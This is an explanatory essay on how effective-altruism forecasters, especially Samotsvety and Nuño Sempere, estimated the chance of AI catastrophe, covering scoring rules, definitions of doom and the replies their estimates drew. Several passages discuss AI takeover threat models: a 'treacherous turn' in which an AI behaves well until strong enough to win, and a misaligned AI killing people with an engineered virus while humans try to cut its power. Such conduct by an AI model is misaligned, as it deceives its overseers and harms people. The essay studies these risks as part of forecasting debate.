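# Forecasters in effective altruism who doubted high estimates of AI catastrophe, and how their doubts were received

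## Forecasting records and estimates of AI catastrophe

Since 2022, several forecasters with measured records of accuracy have published lower estimates of the danger from artificial intelligence than many people who work on that danger. Much of the argument over these estimates took place within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They post research on the EA Forum, a public website where readers can comment and vote. Some of the forecasters belonged to the movement and wrote there. Others took part in studies that the movement's donors funded and its members debated.

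Estimates of AI catastrophe matter in effective altruism because people act on them. 80,000 Hours runs a podcast on the world's most pressing problems and how listeners can use their careers to solve them. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes how its staff include forecasts in their grant write-ups. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets would like to know whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to one in four or one in three hundred. A low estimate doesn't settle that choice, since one percentage point of extinction risk in a world of 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. But it does change how AI safety compares with other uses of the money.

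### How a forecaster earns a record

A forecast can only count towards a record if someone can later check it, so the question needs precise wording and a deadline. Open Philanthropy found a 1964 prediction that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would arrive by 2000, which is too vague to score. But a forecaster could give a probability that a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013, and anyone could check the outcome once the year was over.

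After enough such questions one can look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five happens. Calibration alone is cheap, though: anybody can achieve it by predicting coin flips at 50%. Forecasters therefore also want a measure that rewards them for moving towards 0% or 100% when they have good reason to. The usual one is the Brier score, which Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, define as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

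- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Many published scores use an older version that also adds the squared error on the "no" side, which doubles both figures and makes 2 the worst possible score. On that scale, a person who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that person would have ranked roughly in the middle of the best-known forecasting tournament, and someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time would have matched the very best forecasters, with a score of about 0.13.

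That tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. The word now covers anyone whose short-term forecasts ranked among the most accurate in Tetlock's tournaments or on the platforms of the company that grew out of them. Luck can't explain much of their success, since, according to Kokotajlo, about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters.

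However, superforecasters had shown their skill on fairly specific questions, such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at putting their forecasts on the right side of 50%. Superforecasters still did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Open Philanthropy considers this at least compatible with their accuracy declining slowly over longer periods. Tetlock had written that he saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits.

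Some evidence at that range has since come from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and none of them was a superforecaster, because the category didn't exist yet. The study gives some hope that people can forecast slow-moving subjects 25 years ahead, but it didn't test whether superforecasters can, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe.

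Such a record would also be hard to build. Tetlock's method is to define a question precisely, set a deadline and wait, but the economist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not much use when the prediction is that everyone dies. IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so a good record on them is little evidence that someone can tell 1% from 0.1%. Differences between small probabilities also barely affect the Brier score. If one forecaster gives a disaster 1%, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0002 and 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale, and a few ordinary questions about elections would outweigh that difference. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended a logarithmic score instead, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave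 to what happened. If the disaster does occur, the two forecasters get −4.6 and −2.3, and anyone who had called it impossible gets minus infinity, which no later score can offset. This gives people who forecast rare events a better incentive, but building a record still requires events to score.

Three organisations come up often in the debate. Good Judgment is the commercial successor to the winning team and, according to its *Forecasting Services*, has a network of nearly 200 superforecasters who answer clients' questions. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety, a smaller forecasting group, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first places in 2020 and 2021 in a competition now called INFER, with the 2021 win by a very wide margin. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, assembles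 panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to its *About FRI*.

### What people mean by "doom"

People who discuss these risks often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI ends in disaster, but they don't all have the same disaster in mind. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted these different meanings when the term reached the general public.

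Extinction means that every human dies. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as a world where people live for ever in poverty under a regime they can't remove. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own permanently take control from humans, whether or not humans survive. In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least about 10% of people within a few years, so an engineered pandemic that killed 800 million people would count even if civilisation recovered completely.

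Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability. AI takeover and global catastrophe can happen together, but either can also happen without the other. AI systems might take over without killing many people, and terrorists might kill a billion people with a weapon that AI helped them design while humans stayed in charge of the AI.

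Even someone who is very worried about AI can think extinction much less likely than takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that if AI systems took over, literal extinction would be about 25% likely, and around half of the people now alive would die in expectation. A person who accepts that guess and puts takeover at 40% should put extinction by that route at 10%. Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of 25% for AI takeover by 2100 is about 66 times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction in a tournament the same year. Because the estimates are for different outcomes, that ratio doesn't measure how much the two groups disagreed, though they may well have disagreed a great deal.

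End dates cause the same kind of confusion. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a constant, independent 1% yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to 63.4% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634). People who neglect this can give nearly the same answer for ten years as for a hundred. With AI the yearly risk needn't be constant, since many people expect most of the danger around the time when systems first become much more capable than humans. There is therefore no simple formula for turning a figure for 2035 into one for 2100, and one has to ask the forecaster for both.

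Then there is the difference between conditional and unconditional estimates. A conditional estimate assumes that something else has happened first. "If AI systems outperform people at nearly everything by 2040, the chance of catastrophe is 20%" is conditional, and a speaker who thinks the first part unlikely can say it while being quite relaxed about the future. Karger and colleagues give an illustrative tree of such estimates. It starts with a 50% chance that AI does well on a demanding programming test by 2030. It then asks whether world economic growth exceeds 15% a year by 2045, and finally whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. With strong programming and explosive growth the chance of catastrophe is 20%. With strong programming and slower growth it is 8%, and in the two branches with weaker programming it is 5% and 1%. To get the unconditional figure, one weights each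 branch by how likely it is:

0.5 × (0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8%) + 0.5 × (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1%) = 7.4%

Quoting only the first branch would make this forecaster sound nearly three times as worried as the whole tree implies. Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument, which several superforecasters later reviewed, also uses conditional steps like these.

### The range of estimates

Estimates within the movement differ enormously, even once the definitions are settled. Carlsmith, a philosopher, first put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A speaker at an effective altruism conference in 2023 multiplied a series of admittedly made-up inputs, adjusted the result, and arrived at a 19% chance of doom, meaning mainly that AI rather than humanity decides the long-term future. The speaker advised the audience not to give the number much weight, since it might be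 different the next day. Other estimates exceed 80%.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields, surveyed those due to attend. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

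The question covers both extinction and disempowerment, and respondents interpreted it differently. One put extinction below 10% and most of the risk in disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of extinction alone, and it can't be compared directly with 0.38%. It also doesn't represent AI researchers in general, because people who think the danger is small seldom go into AI safety and are even less likely to be invited to a summit about it. In the discussion after publication, one attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas. The figure is still about the best available measure of what prominent people in AI safety believe.

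Their numbers aren't unusual among well-known figures in AI either. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this alongside two other estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates again cover different outcomes and periods. Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

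### Two readings of a low number

A reader with a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe can treat a low estimate from someone with an excellent forecasting record as evidence about that risk. On this view, weighing arguments and assigning sensible probabilities is a general skill, and people who have shown it deserve some weight even from readers who can't find the flaw in the case for doom. Kokotajlo gives this view some support. He thought the habits that helped in the tournament looked like general ways of finding the truth, and forecasters who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others. He also warned that the results don't directly show how predictable advanced AI is.

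A reader can also take the low number as a sign that the forecaster hasn't understood the arguments. The case for high risk is long, technical and unlike anything in the news, and a generalist who spends a few hours on it may fall back on the fact that the world has never ended before. The long-range study partly supports this view, since specialists were more accurate on nuclear proliferation, where technical knowledge might be expected to help. But Tetlock and colleagues had also suggested a reason to mistrust specialists, who have career incentives to see high risk in their own subject.

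If ignorance explains the low estimates, they should rise as the forecasters study the arguments and talk to the people who hold them. If the forecasters' skill carries over to AI, they should also do well on questions about AI that resolve within a few years. Neither test is perfect, because a person can understand an argument and still find it weak, or be right about next year's AI systems and wrong about catastrophe. Still, a low estimate alone doesn't show that a forecaster has missed the point. Stronger evidence would be a premise that the forecaster misstated, or a change of mind after someone explained the argument.

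## Samotsvety's group forecasts of 2022

Samotsvety's members studied the case for AI catastrophe before they put numbers on it, so their forecasts are a useful first check on the idea that low estimates come from ignorance. One of the founders, Nuño Sempere, went on to argue publicly against high estimates, and it's easy to assume that the group as a whole gave a low one. It didn't. In September 2022 Samotsvety published the forecasts of eleven members, who together put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. (An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its makers didn't intend.)

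### A book review and five questions

The forecasts grew out of a review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about our responsibilities to future generations. MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. Eli Lifland, another of Samotsvety's founders, thought this much too low. Posting as elifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, he gave 35%, which he reached mainly by assigning a probability to each of the six steps in Joe Carlsmith's argument and multiplying:

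0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.35

He added that he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought.

Lifland also described Samotsvety's discussion of Carlsmith's report. The group had mostly invited people for their good scores and reasonable comments, without screening their opinions, and he had "expected tons of skepticism". Instead, almost everyone seemed to put the chance of power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. Even so, he didn't want readers to change their minds much because of what generalist forecasters thought. He put more trust in people with good judgment who had worked on the question for years.

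A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked for the group's numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had separately asked for forecasts on three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lifland surveyed the members on all five questions and published the results about a week after his review.

The eleven were Lifland, Sempere, Misha Yagudin, Tolga Bilge, Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman, Greg Justice, Jared Leibowich, Alex Lyzhov, Jonathan Mann and Pablo Stafforini. According to profiles that Samotsvety updated in 2023, they included an epidemiology student, a philosopher, a finance professional and a doctoral student in machine learning. At least four were superforecasters. Eight of the profiles give Brier scores from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and each is 21% to 37% lower (better) than the median listed beside it.

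Most of the forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report, though those short of time may have skimmed it or watched a presentation. They had gone through it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland had researched how to make AI systems robust against adversarial inputs as an undergraduate, and had then worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

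Here are the results:

| Question | All 11 | 5 who were not highly engaged effective altruists before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
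| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Carlsmith uses "APS" for AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can plan as agents, and understand their strategic situation. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The FTX Foundation similarly defined AGI as AI that transforms the economy, or the world in some other way, as profoundly as cheap and complete substitutes for human labour would.

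Lifland calculated separate figures for the five to address the worry that effective altruists' forecasts simply reflected their movement's opinions. The five gave clearly lower chances of takeover and catastrophe than the whole group did, but a slightly higher chance that transformative AI would arrive this century. So the five differed from the whole group on what happens once such AI exists. Dividing the chance of takeover by the chance of transformative AI gives about 31% for the whole group and about 16% for the five.

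That gap gives some support to people who suspect that belonging to the movement raises estimates. But 14% is more than four times MacAskill's figure, and MacAskill helped to found effective altruism. The five also weren't strictly outsiders. They had discussed the same report with the same colleagues, one of them already sympathised with the movement, and several had become more involved in it since joining the group. The group had also recruited some members through social connections, which Lifland said made it lean somewhat more towards effective altruism.

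The skeptics in Samotsvety were individual members rather than the group as a whole. Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, and the lowest answer on takeover was 3%, the same as MacAskill's estimate. The members were very good forecasters and spent weeks on the argument, but their answers in the survey still differed by a factor of thirty. Nobody published what they had believed before they read Carlsmith, so it is unclear whether the discussions raised their estimates.

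### Turning eleven answers into one

For each headline figure, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer, then took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. For example, if five people answered 2%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, he would drop the 2% and the 90%, and the other three would give a figure of about 23%.

1. Drop the 2% and the 90%, which leaves 10%, 20% and 50%.
2. Convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.111, 0.25 and 1.
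3. Multiply the odds and take the cube root, because three answers are left: (0.111 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.303.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.303 / (1 + 0.303) = 23%.

The plain average of all five answers would have been 34%. Dropping the extremes prevents one very confident person from skewing the result. Working with odds gives 1% and 99% equal and opposite effects, and makes the difference between 1% and 0.1% matter, though it has almost no effect on a plain average.

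The method also makes the smaller group's figures rather fragile. If Lifland trimmed the five answers in the same way, the 14% is based on only three.

Some readers found the ranges alarmingly wide. In the comments, one person replied that a single person's estimates on such questions also vary a lot, and quoted Carlsmith's admission that his own moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Another thought a narrow range would have been more worrying, because it might mean the forecasters had copied each other. The same commenter said that one or two outliers at each end produced most of the width on a few questions.

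### Whose forecasts deserve weight

Lifland also ranked the sources he would defer to on existential risk from AI, from most weight to least:

1. individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on forecasting this risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential report on when transformative AI would arrive
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. a combined forecast by superforecasters
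4. AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent much time on forecasting the risk
5. everything else, to which he gave little weight

He was least sure about the AI experts, who he thought could belong anywhere from second to fourth place.

The last category included Metaculus, a website where anyone can open an account and forecast. Lifland thought it rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. The category also included surveys of AI experts. Lifland thought most AI researchers don't see it as their job to think about what very powerful AI will do, and so have incoherent opinions about it. In the comments he pointed out that researchers in one large survey had given wildly different answers about human-level machine intelligence and the full automation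 of labour, though the answers should have been close. Yagudin took the experts more seriously. A survey of language researchers had moved him somewhat towards later arrival dates for advanced AI and a lower estimate of the risk.

An obvious objection to favouring people who have spent more time on AI risk is that those who aren't worried seldom spend years on it. But Lifland didn't simply rank people by how high their estimates were. He put Carlsmith at the top, even though Carlsmith's estimate at the time was just over 10% for 2070, well below Lifland's own 35% for 2100.

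Lifland's case for ranking his own group above the superforecasters was weaker, and he admitted that he was biased. When a commenter asked for evidence, he cited the group's results on INFER and two questions that superforecasters had got wrong, one of them about Covid cases. The commenter replied that anyone looking for bad misses by an elite group could find a few, and that a fair comparison would need a set of questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would be excited to see a tournament between the two groups. A superforecaster in the same discussion conceded that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, since nobody rewards them for investigating every question deeply. But he or she added that Samotsvety was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment and had less sophisticated ways of combining forecasts.

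Another reader was puzzled that Metaculus forecasters gave about 2–2.5%, a tenth of Samotsvety's figure, and asked whether forecasts of such risks were too unreliable to deserve much weight. One person replied that Lifland alone was about as accurate on Metaculus as the whole crowd combined, so eleven people like him should beat it comfortably. Someone else mentioned the running joke that predicting survival is risk-free, since nobody will be around to lose points if the world ends. Part of the gap also comes from the questions, because the Metaculus series concerned disasters that kill a large share of humanity, and an AI takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count. I doubt this explains the whole gap.

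### Missing reasons and a mixed-up ratio

The post contained almost no arguments. Lifland explained that the forecasters hadn't had time to write theirs up, and referred to the reasoning in his book review. From the post, readers can see that one forecaster answered 3% and another 91.5%, but not which of Carlsmith's premises they disagreed about, or whether either had misunderstood one. Readers can only decide how far to trust the forecasters' records, which come from other kinds of questions.

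The mixture of conditional and unconditional figures also led to an error in a newsletter that summarised the post. Its writer compared the 25% for takeover with the 38% for existential catastrophe and concluded that takeover made up roughly two-thirds of the risk from AI. Lifland pointed out that the 38% was conditional on AGI having arrived, while the 25% included the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. He divided the 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI to get 31%, which put takeover at 82% of the risk (31 / 38). The writer accepted the mistake and promised a correction. The 82% is still rough because the two questions have different end dates and define advanced AI differently.

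### What the group and its members forecast later

In January 2023 Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked the group for new estimates of when AGI would arrive. This time AGI meant an AI system that could pass for a well-informed human under questioning by judges trying to expose it. The eight members who took part gave average probabilities of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). They had used the newest systems, and had begun to think through AI progress year by year and rely less on general base rates. They had also discussed whether the arguments they encountered were a biased selection. The group warned that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

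Epoch AI rated Samotsvety's forecast the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters, who also have strong records, gave only about a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 in a 2022 tournament. Their question used a different test for AGI, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed.

The group's next forecast on AI risk covered a shorter period and a smaller disaster. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) asked members how likely AI was to cause more than a million deaths in any single year of the next ten. Six people answered, with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 9.7%, while a plain average would have given 17%. The group put war at 23% and natural pandemics at 22%.

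One forecaster's comment shows how a person could get to 40%. They put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, the chance of a million deaths if it arrived at 70%, and the chance if it didn't at 20%:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

Another wrote that their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%. These answers don't show that the group had become less worried since 2022, because the 10% includes wars fought with AI and deliberate misuse, leaves out a takeover that kills few people, and stops in 2034. In the discussion of the EA Forum version, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, someone replied that the exercise was "pretty casual" and that one could easily imagine putting ten or a hundred times more effort into it. The 2024 answers were anonymous, so one can't tell which members had changed their minds. As of May 2026, Samotsvety had posted no newer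 forecasts on its blog.

In 2025 Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In the ending its authors considered more likely, misaligned AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described Lifland as ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative.

He has been fairly open that forecasting skill can settle little of that case. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, he called predicting alignment one of the hardest parts of the project. Asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, he said it was probably because "that was the median view of our team going in", and that such views are hard to change. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, because keeping them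 alive would require so little of it.

His timelines have shortened considerably since 2022, when he gave 10–15% to transformative AI within ten years. In the interview his median for AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task was 2035, and he thought he might soon bring it forward to 2034. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They estimated that AI progress had so far run at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland had allowed for some delay by giving 2030 as his median date for a superhuman coder, because he distrusted his team's earlier model, which gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

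## Nuño Sempere's doubts about reasoning with imperfect concepts

Samotsvety's 2022 forecast came with almost no arguments, but four months later Nuño Sempere, one of the group's founders, wrote his down. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) explained why he felt uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He still thought the risk was important. He estimated about a 40% chance that "advanced-power-seeking AI systems" would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom, for which he gave no date.

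Sempere's 40% accounts for a good part of his disagreement with Eli Lifland, whose 35% estimate started from an 80% chance that such systems become feasible. Replacing that 80% with Sempere's 40% and keeping Lifland's other five numbers lowers the product to 17%. The comparison is rough because Lifland was forecasting to 2100 and Sempere to 2070, but it suggests that they disagreed as much over whether such systems would exist as over what would happen if they did.

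Sempere thought the gap between his 10% and the much higher estimates didn't matter much in practice. It made him a bit more concerned about risks other than AI, and more in favour of things like bunkers, which might help in several kinds of disaster.

He also listed the post's weaknesses before he made his case. He warned that putting a feeling of unease into words can turn into inventing reasons for it, so he wanted to keep giving the feeling itself some weight. Some of his points were controversial and others "dead obvious", and people disagreed about which were which. The most serious weakness was that he was reacting to a worldview he had picked up between 2016 and 2019 and, by his own account, had not fully digested. It came from a cluster of groups around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began to warn about superhuman AI in the 2000s. He admitted that perhaps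 nobody held that worldview any more, and that he was largely arguing with his past self. If so, a reader could accept the whole post and still think the best arguments of 2023 justified a high estimate.

Sempere also distrusted how arguments about AI reach people and the social pressures around those arguments. He leaned towards thinking that doom would require many things to all go wrong. Readers can judge his doubts about the concepts separately from these views.

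### Ideas from before deep learning

MIRI's early work predates the success of deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on data. Sempere thought many of the arguments he had absorbed came from imagining one of two older kinds of AI. The first, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The second, Eurisko, was a program from around 1980 that searched for useful rules of thumb and could modify its own rules, and people worried about what a vastly more powerful version might do.

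He named several concerns that make sense for a super-Eurisko but might not apply by default to AI systems in the near future:

- values alien to humans
- a desire for total world domination
- a tendency to end up maximising a single measure of how good outcomes are
- strategic skill good enough for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win
- self-improvement

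Sempere thought that some of the old concerns would carry over to deep learning, but he didn't know which ones or to what extent, so he lowered his probability. He considered the older pictures a good way to come up with things that could go wrong, but not evidence that they would.

The longest reply came from Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI. He thanked Sempere for writing the post but argued that deep learning had made doom more likely. He called it "a surprisingly opaque and indirect way of building intelligent systems", which gives developers few ways to control how a system reasons internally. He thought humanity had been unlucky in three ways: AI had started to work well before people had much time to learn how to align it, researchers had got it working without learning much about how intelligence works, and the methods that succeeded were harder to understand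 than most earlier kinds of AI.

Sempere asked what Bensinger was comparing deep learning with. A trained network tends to do the kinds of things its training rewarded. Sempere thought this was safer than an AI that maximises a programmed goal, since nobody knows how to write such a goal properly. GPT-3, a language model they both used as an example, seemed "wildly more safe" to him than a self-improving AI of the older type would have been at the same level of ability.

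Bensinger replied that this was the wrong comparison because GPT-3 wasn't an AGI. He said one should compare an AGI built by deep learning with an AGI of the older type, or GPT-3 with whatever weak systems people would have built on the way to it. He was right that the safety of a weak system is little evidence about the safety of a strong one. But he only gave reasons to expect both types of AGI to be dangerous, and didn't show that the older type would have been safer.

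His point about opacity exposes a gap in Sempere's reasoning. If the technology changes, some old reasons for worry may no longer apply, but new ones may appear, and a forecaster has to count both. Sempere lowered his estimate to allow for old reasons no longer applying, but didn't say much about new ones.

Someone could also study deep learning closely and still give a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe. One commenter recommended that Sempere talk to Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, lower than Sempere's own estimate. Pope thought that human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of deep learning, and that people might be able to guide a similar process in AI systems.

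### An argument without a date

Sempere described a common argument for the danger of AI, which goes roughly like this:

1. An arbitrarily intelligent process would be a great danger to humanity, so there must be some level of intelligence at which the danger begins.
2. If AI keeps improving, it will eventually match a human mind and then greatly exceed it.
3. AI will therefore become dangerous.

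He agreed with this as a claim about the limit, where intelligence keeps growing without end, but doubted that it could justify specific predictions about the near future. Even if a forecaster correctly predicted that AI would outperform humans in 2040, the danger might begin at that level of intelligence or far above it, so the argument is compatible with a catastrophe in 2041, in 2080 or later. Sempere also expected some long-run dangers to appear first in a limited and less harmful form.

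A commenter connected this with the AI researcher Katja Grace's complaint about reasoning in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". For example, people notice some economic pressure to build AI agents, then reason as if nothing could resist it. The commenter thought that stories of AI takeover often skipped practical obstacles. An AI trying to kill everyone with an engineered virus would need materials and a good laboratory. It might get little chance to test its design, and people could cut its power or fight back.

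Bensinger thought that people who are reassured by the weakness of current AI keep mistaking a reason to expect AGI later for a reason to expect that nobody will ever build it. He compared them to people who saw no need to worry in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 because the AI of the day wasn't frightening. He thought extra years would help only if somebody used them to solve alignment. Milder systems in the meantime would reassure him only if he could see a likely way for them to prevent anyone from building dangerous ones later.

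Another commenter suggested such a way, a worldwide moratorium under which humanity would stop before reaching superintelligence. Bensinger liked the idea of delay but considered a 50-year delay much less realistic than solving alignment.

Sempere and Bensinger partly agreed about timing. Sempere was arguing against an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and his argument is a good one against any estimate with a date. Bensinger accepted that timelines were much more uncertain than the danger. He also thought the date mattered less, because it would be no less of a tragedy if AI killed everyone a few years after his own death. Someone could therefore accept Sempere's point about dates, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 40%, and still expect disaster whenever AGI arrived.

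### Adapting to AGI

Under the heading "AGI, so what?", Sempere suggested that AI might reach a level that forecasters had agreed to call AGI without changing the world much. Previous generations would have thought it magic, but people might adapt to it as they have to electricity, the internet and social media. He granted that AGI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but he didn't think this committed him to the most extreme transformation possible.

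Whether AGI could arrive and leave life much as it was depends on the definition. The FTX Foundation's definition rules this out because it requires a transformation. The test in Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast was whether an AI could pass for a human under questioning, and an AI could do that while most people kept their jobs and daily habits. A forecaster who expects an AI to pass that test shouldn't simply reuse the probability as the first step of an argument for catastrophe.

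Bensinger rejected the comparison with the industrial revolution because a steam engine can't do science. He said he would be very surprised by an AI that could do everything a human physicist does but couldn't do other sciences or outperform people. He pointed to Go, where AI went in about a year from being unable to win a match against the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the best. He expected something similar in science, for several reasons. Developers can give an AI more hardware, which nobody can do for a brain. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Evolution never selected people for their ability to do science, so human scientists are probably far from the limit.

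Another commenter thought Sempere was underestimating speed. Large companies are powerful today but slow, because people find it hard to coordinate. Companies run by AI could be fast and consistent in their strategy, and society would have less time to adapt to them. The comparison with electricity, which took decades to spread, doesn't really address this objection.

### The land value tax

Sempere worried more broadly that an argument can look sound at every step and still fail because its concepts don't quite fit the world. His example was the land value tax. Followers of the economist Henry George want governments to raise all their revenue by taxing the value of land, excluding anything built on it. They argue that an income tax can discourage work, but a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. And because nothing the owner does affects the value of the site, the tax shouldn't distort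 the owner's decisions. This reasoning has persuaded many people.

Sempere mentioned two possible flaws in the tax. First, someone has to measure the value of the land, which may create its own inefficiencies. The second objection came from the economist David Friedman. As Sempere understood it, the tax rewards people for the difference their improvements make given what everyone else has done, when it should reward them by their Shapley value. In game theory, a person's Shapley value is their share of a joint gain, calculated by averaging what they add over every order in which the participants could have joined.

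For example, suppose a theatre and a railway station each add nothing to the value of an area alone, but together add £10 million. Removing either one would lose the whole £10 million, so each appears to have contributed all of it, and rewarding both on that basis would cost £20 million. The Shapley value gives £5 million to each, because each adds nothing if built first and £10 million if built second. However, Shapley values are much harder to estimate.

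Sempere thought that problems of this kind were severe for predictions ten or thirty years ahead, when "the concepts shift like sand under your feet". The land value tax example shows that a persuasive argument can hide a flaw for a long time, but not which way the flaw biases the conclusion. A land value tax could have both of these problems and still do less damage than an income tax. Similarly, the arguments for AI catastrophe could rest on poor concepts, and the true risk could be lower, higher or about the same.

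### From a model to an overall estimate

Sempere distinguished between the probability a model gives and an all-things-considered probability, which also allows for the model being wrong. If he used Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive, he would put in his own assumptions and then add more uncertainty to the result. His "weak impression" was that some of the people most worried about AI skipped this last step.

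Suppose a model says that the chance of catastrophe is 80%. You think there is a 50% chance that the model is roughly right, and if it's wrong you would put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Your overall estimate is then:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%

A great deal can depend on the figure for what happens if the model is wrong. Here is how the overall estimate changes with that figure, and with your trust in the model:

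| Chance that the 80% model is right | 0.1% if it's wrong | 5% if it's wrong | 50% if it's wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 42.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 12.5% | 53% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 50% |

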